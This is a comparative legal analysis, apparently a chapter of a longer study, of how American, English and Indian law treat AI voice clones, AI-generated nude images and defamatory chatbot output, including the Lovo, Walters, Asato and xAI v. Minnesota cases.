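The American right of publicity varies by state. According to Rijo, 35 states recognised it in 2020. In New York, sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law forbid the use of a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. They don't cover a cloned voice in an unpaid joke video, and New York has no broader right that does. California's section 3344 requires a knowing use in advertising or products. It awards the greater of $750 or actual damages, plus the profits from the use.

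Courts have been generous within these commercial limits. In 1988 an American federal appeals court held that Ford and its advertising agency had appropriated Bette Midler's identity by hiring a backup singer to imitate her, and a jury awarded her $400,000. A year later the Hamburg court reached a similar result on a dead comedian's voice. Midler's award was about a hundred times what Manfred Lehmann received in Berlin, though her case concerned a car company's advertising and his concerned two YouTube videos. In 1992 the same American court let the game-show presenter Vanna White sue Samsung over a robot in a blonde wig beside a letter board, much as a Rome judge had protected Lucio Dalla's woollen cap and glasses.

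California also limits what performers can sign away. A 2024 statute voids a contract clause that lets a digital replica replace a performer's in-person work if the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the use and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. A Californian performer can therefore rely on the statute instead of persuading judges to read a vague contract narrowly, as the singer in the Seoul case had to do.

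Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, comes closest to regulating developers through a private right. It protects a person's voice, real or simulated, and imposes liability on anyone who distributes technology whose primary purpose is to reproduce an identifiable person's voice or likeness without authorisation. It also applies to anyone who publishes a voice or likeness knowing that the person has not authorised it, whether or not the use is advertising. A company that sells a clone of one particular actor's voice would struggle to deny that this is the product's primary purpose. The maker of a general voice generator, which works with any sample a user uploads, could point to many lawful uses. No German or French statute on personality rights mentions the makers of tools.

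### The voice actors against Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two American voice actors, recorded scripts for customers on the freelance site Fiverr for $1,200 and $400 respectively. They allege that the customers worked for Lovo, a company that sells synthetic speech, and that Lovo then offered clones of the actors' voices to its subscribers. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York ruled on Lovo's request to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the facts the claimants allege are true.

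Most of the federal claims failed, as Gatto explains in *Voices on Trial*. Copyright in a recording stops people from copying it, but doesn't cover a new recording that mimics the voice, however closely. The trade mark claim for false association failed because the actors had no protectable mark. The judge also dismissed the claim that Lovo had infringed copyright by training on their recordings, but let the actors rewrite it with more detail.

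The claims under sections 50 and 51 survived. The judge held that the sections protect living people, cover any recognisable likeness and extend to digital clones. The actors can also pursue Lovo for breach of contract and for misleading its subscribers about the rights they were buying. Lovo did not raise a free speech defence, so the ruling does not indicate whether one would succeed.

New York has gone further than Germany on the liability of companies that supply cloned voices. No German court has decided whether such a company infringes the general right of personality. The New York judge accepted that the actors could sue a supplier directly, and did not require either of them to be famous. But the ruling only lets the case continue, and the actors have yet to prove their allegations.

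The federal NO FAKES bill would remove some of the differences between states, but after its committee vote in June it still needed the approval of both chambers. The version that senators introduced in 2025 would, like the Tennessee act, cover products designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas of particular people. It would not cover most general-purpose models.

### Section 230 and chatbots that defame

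Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The European and Brazilian safe harbours usually end once a victim complains, but Section 230 protection does not, so an American platform can leave a defamatory fake online after notice without being liable. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty, and victims cannot sue under the act.

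Section 230 leaves intellectual property law untouched, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether a state right of publicity counts as intellectual property. A victim's claim against a platform can therefore depend on which court hears it.

An AI company has a weaker claim to Section 230 protection than a platform does. Section 230 covers information from another provider, and anyone even partly responsible for creating the information counts as a provider. As with Brazil's rules on third-party content, the company's case is weakest when its chatbot invents an accusation and stronger when a user supplies both the photograph and the request to undress the person in it.

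Fault has been another obstacle for claimants in defamation cases. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The judge found that the journalist could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and the journalist's own doubts, and that Walters had shown neither negligence nor any damage. A German court could have ordered OpenAI to stop repeating the accusation without finding the company negligent.

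Other suits have not resolved the legal question. Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck in August 2025 over false statements by its chatbot. Starbuck then sued Google. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, had already sued Google over an AI Overview claiming that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Neither case against Google had produced a ruling on liability by the end of 2025. Wolf River's complaint resembles that of the Munich publishers, but the publishers sought an injunction, which they got within months, while Wolf River wants compensation for lost business.

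American judges traditionally refuse to ban a defamatory statement before trial, because they regard that as a prior restraint on speech. Some will issue a narrow order after a final ruling that the statement is false.

### Minnesota's ban on undressing tools

The First Amendment to the US Constitution also limits what legislators can do. If a law restricts protected speech because of its content, the state usually has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. A Minnesota statute is now a test of how this applies to AI companies.

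The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, program or other service to let users "nudify" a picture or video of an identifiable person, or to do so for them. Nudifying means showing an intimate part that the original did not, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe it belongs to the person depicted. That person can claim up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal costs. The state attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The act exempts software that requires technical skill from the user, which probably protects ordinary photo editors.

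The act makes no exception for people who consent, and it applies whether or not the company knew about the image or tried to prevent it. Jeff Kosseff, a law professor, described this as basically strict liability in an interview for MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He added that the act defines the inner thigh as an intimate part and applies to satire of public officials.

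xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the act took effect. Its complaint accepts that Minnesota may prohibit people from spreading fake nudes without consent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over nation's first AI 'nudification' law*, but argues that the act goes far beyond this and could catch pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* reports one of its examples, an AI picture of the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. xAI also calculated that a company whose users made 100,000 prohibited images could owe $50 billion.

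In the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the state replied with the testimony of three women whose trusted friend had made fake pornography of them and dozens of others. One of the three had missed two months of work. The state also argued that any free speech interest belongs to Grok's users, not xAI, and that the company could adjust its tool to avoid the problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the US Justice Department filed in support of xAI's challenge.

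On 4 September the district judge, Donovan Frank, refused to suspend the act while the case continued. He reasoned that a company that really feared irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months to sue, and that the balance of harms tipped "steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The ruling did not assess whether the act is constitutional (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). A few days later he also refused to suspend it during xAI's appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*).

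The federal appeals court for the region, the Eighth Circuit, paused Minnesota's AI nudification ban on 2 October in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). In February the same court had left Minnesota's separate law on election deepfakes in force, partly because a state legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The October judges evidently did not find xAI's shorter delay decisive, but without their reasons nobody can tell how seriously they doubt the act itself.

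On 4 November, while the appeal was still under review, Kosseff (2026) suggested in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that the appeal might settle what state of mind an AI company must have to be liable. There appears to have been no decision by early December.

The First Amendment does not necessarily protect undressing tools. xAI's best arguments against Minnesota's act rest on its lack of exceptions for explicit consent or adequate safeguards, both of which the EU's new ban includes. A state law that copied the EU's wording would have a much better chance of surviving a challenge. Kosseff already considers Minnesota's position stronger than California's, because the California law on deceptive election material, which a court largely blocked in 2025, restricted political speech.

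Nobody has settled whose speech an AI image is, either. Kosseff expects courts to consider the company, the person who writes the prompt and the recipient. Minnesota's argument that xAI has no speech interest of its own resembles the Munich judges' view that an algorithm's opinion expresses nobody's conviction.

### England: claims without an image right

English courts have repeatedly refused to recognise a right to one's own image. A famous person can instead sue for passing off, a tort that protects a trader's goodwill against misrepresentation. In 1999 a radio station sent advertisers a photograph of the racing driver Eddie Irvine, altered so that the mobile phone in his hand became a radio. The courts held that this falsely implied an endorsement, and on appeal Irvine received £25,000, the least he would have charged for one. The award resembles the licence fee in Lehmann's case, but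 the claim depended on Irvine's fame, because an unknown person has no goodwill to protect.

English law has protected voices less well. In 1959 the Court of Appeal refused the actor Alastair Sim a pre-trial order against Heinz, whose television advertisement used an imitation of his voice. That is the clearest English precedent on imitated voices, though a modern judge might well treat a convincing clone as a false endorsement.

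English law gives people who are not famous three other claims. Misuse of private information, which judges developed from breach of confidence, protects matters in which a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. Data protection law still largely follows the GDPR, so it covers altered photographs and invented facts about identifiable people, and it allows compensation for distress. Defamation does not require proof of fault, but since 2013 claimants have had to show serious harm to their reputation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also makes it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, even if the creator never shares it, which French criminal law does not do.

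Jess Asato, a Labour member of parliament, is testing the first two claims against xAI. After she publicly criticised Elon Musk and Grok, users prompted the chatbot to make sexualised images of her. She says one video showed her being chloroformed before a sexual assault. In June 2026 she sued in the High Court for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. In July she added a request for "effective and permanent technical measures" to prevent Grok from making such images, according to Stanciuc. Her lawyers argue that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the images possible. xAI denies liability.

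Asato's request goes further than the Amsterdam judge's order because it asks for technical measures, but it would protect only her. If she wins, an English court will have bound a developer without relying on an image right. Her case would also help people who are not politicians, because neither of her claims depends on fame or commercial use.

### India: wide orders from common-law judges

India is the strongest counterexample to a simple divide between civil-law and common-law countries. It has no statute on personality rights. Its judges created them from constitutional values and ordinary private law, much as the German Federal Court of Justice did in 1954. In 1994 the Supreme Court recognised a right to be let alone, and in 2017 nine of its judges held that privacy is a fundamental right under the constitution's guarantee of life and personal liberty. High courts combine this constitutional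 right with passing off and copyright.

In September 2023 the Delhi High Court barred named and unknown defendants from exploiting the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image, voice and catchphrase "jhakaas", including through AI. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court protected the singer Arijit Singh against websites that offered AI versions of his voice. It held that providing a tool that converts any voice into a celebrity's without permission violates the celebrity's personality rights. German and French courts have not yet held that providing such a tool is itself a violation.

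Courts often issue such orders within days, before hearing the defendants, and can require platforms to delete listed pages. Most of the orders are interim, and few lead to a full judgment that tests the reasoning. Judges are sometimes more cautious. In 2024 the Delhi High Court protected the actor Jackie Shroff against several sellers and an AI chatbot, but refused to block a YouTuber's humorous video about him without first hearing the YouTuber, out of concern for creative expression.

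Most claimants in India have been film stars, singers and other public figures, and the court orders are based largely on the commercial value of their fame. *Rethinking Personality Rights In Age Of Non-Commercial Deepfakes* (Chaurasia, 2026) discusses non-commercial deepfakes, which this reasoning fits badly. An unknown Indian whose colleague clones their voice could rely on the constitutional right to privacy, but would have far fewer precedents to cite than a film star. India has very wide remedies but lacks the clear rule, found in German and French law, that everyone has personality rights.

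### Three cases in five places

The table applies the law to three cases. In the first, somebody posts a joke video that uses the cloned voice of a colleague who isn't famous, and earns nothing from it. In the second, a user makes a nude image from a woman's photograph with an AI tool and posts it. In the third, a chatbot falsely tells one user that a neighbour has a fraud conviction.

| | Cloned voice in a joke video | Undressed image | False accusation by a chatbot |
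|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Video's maker: removal if dignity outweighs the joke; damages only for a serious violation | User: removal and damages. Toolmaker: an order to stop, though no personality-rights ruling confirms this | Company running the chatbot: order to stop without fault; damages if careless |
| France | Video's maker: removal and moral damage; possible crime if the fake is neither obvious nor labelled | User: removal, moral damage and prosecution. Toolmaker: possible prosecution as an accomplice | Company running the chatbot: defamation, with a short deadline if the statement is public; correction under the GDPR |
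| Brazil | Video's maker: removal, and moral damage if the joke harms honour | User: moral damage and prosecution. Toolmaker: regulators' orders, and possibly damages without fault | Company running the chatbot: possibly damages without fault, unless a court treats the answer as third-party content |
| New York | Video's maker: usually nothing, unless the video states a damaging falsehood. Seller of a ready-made clone: possible publicity claim | User: damages, punitive damages and an injunction. Toolmaker: claims over a dangerous design, so far uncertain | Company running the chatbot: damages if the claimant proves fault; hardly ever an order before trial |
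| England | Video's maker: perhaps data protection; defamation only for serious harm | User: damages, an injunction and prosecution. Toolmaker: privacy and data protection, as in Asato's pending case | Company running the chatbot: defamation without fault, if harm is serious; correction under data protection law |

The legal systems differ least on fake nude images. New York's section 52-c lets the person depicted sue whoever publishes a sexually explicit fake without consent, and a disclaimer on the image is no defence. The victim need not be famous, and no one need have made money from the image. American legislators evidently thought this harm serious enough to go beyond the right of publicity.

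The toolmaker's liability is about equally uncertain in all five places. Even where a personality right exists, claimants would be relying on a pending case, a regulator or an untested argument. The Amsterdam order bound a developer, but the judge based it on data protection and general tort law.

In Germany, France and Brazil, a general personality right gives the colleague in the joke video a claim that a judge must take seriously, even if the video's maker wins in the end. In New York, the colleague usually has no claim against the maker. If a company sold a ready-made clone of the voice, the colleague might have a better claim against that company than against the maker, because the company used the voice in trade. Tennessee law would protect the colleague better than New York law, since it covers some publication outside advertising.

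### How much of the difference comes from the civil-law tradition?

Civil-law protection does not depend on fame or commerce, which sets it apart mainly from American law. Asato's claims do not require fame or a sale, and India's constitutional right to privacy belongs to everyone.

American and English law also allow some injunctions without proof of fault. Under New York's section 51, a person can stop an unauthorised commercial use without proving that the defendant knew it was unauthorised, and knowledge matters mainly for extra damages. An English judge can stop even an innocent trader from passing off.

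The advantage of civil law is that courts can issue early orders against false statements. An American court would almost certainly have refused to issue the Hamburg and Munich orders against xAI and Google. Since 1891, English judges have normally refused to ban an allegedly defamatory statement before trial if the defendant intends to prove it true. This rule protects newspapers that have done their research, but it makes less sense for a claim that a chatbot made up, and a company with no evidence might not be able to use it. Someone who has just discovered that a search engine calls them a fraudster would probably benefit more from the German order than from damages several years later.

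The weight courts give to dignity against free speech differs more between Europe and America than between civil-law and common-law countries. English judges, like German ones, weigh privacy against expression under the European Convention on Human Rights, and neither right has automatic priority. American judges first ask whether the speech falls within a recognised exception to free-speech protection, such as defamation or obscenity. If it does not, the victim's humiliation carries little weight. In 1988 the US Supreme Court threw out damages awarded to the preacher Jerry Falwell over a magazine parody that portrayed him as having sex with his mother, because readers could not reasonably have taken it as fact. A German court would have had to consider whether the parody violated his human dignity, and might well have sided with him.

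The European approach gives satirists less certainty. An American satirist with a voice generator can usually predict that an unpaid, obvious parody is safe, while a German or French one has to guess how a judge will weigh the competing interests.

American law gives victims stronger tools for recovering money and obtaining evidence. Juries can award large sums, and victims can often hire lawyers who are paid only if they win. Pre-trial discovery lets claimants demand a company's internal documents, such as safety tests and complaints, far more widely than the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have allowed in Europe. According to a brief from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, five children have brought a class action against xAI in California, and two Arkansas families have sued over images of their daughters. The office also reports that SpaceX, xAI's parent, has set aside more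 than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. By comparison, the penalties in the Amsterdam case cannot exceed €10 million per company.

Class actions, treble-damages statutes and the Dutch procedure that let Offlimits sue for people it never named do not require a personality right. England has a data protection law similar to the one Offlimits used, but no equally convenient procedure. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court blocked a damages claim against Google on behalf of about four million iPhone users because the claimant had not shown what each of them had suffered. A British foundation that wanted an order like the Amsterdam one would have to find another route or persuade individual victims to come forward, as Asato did.

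American claimants also avoid the difficulty of enforcing a foreign order against xAI, Google or OpenAI, because these companies have most of their assets in the United States.
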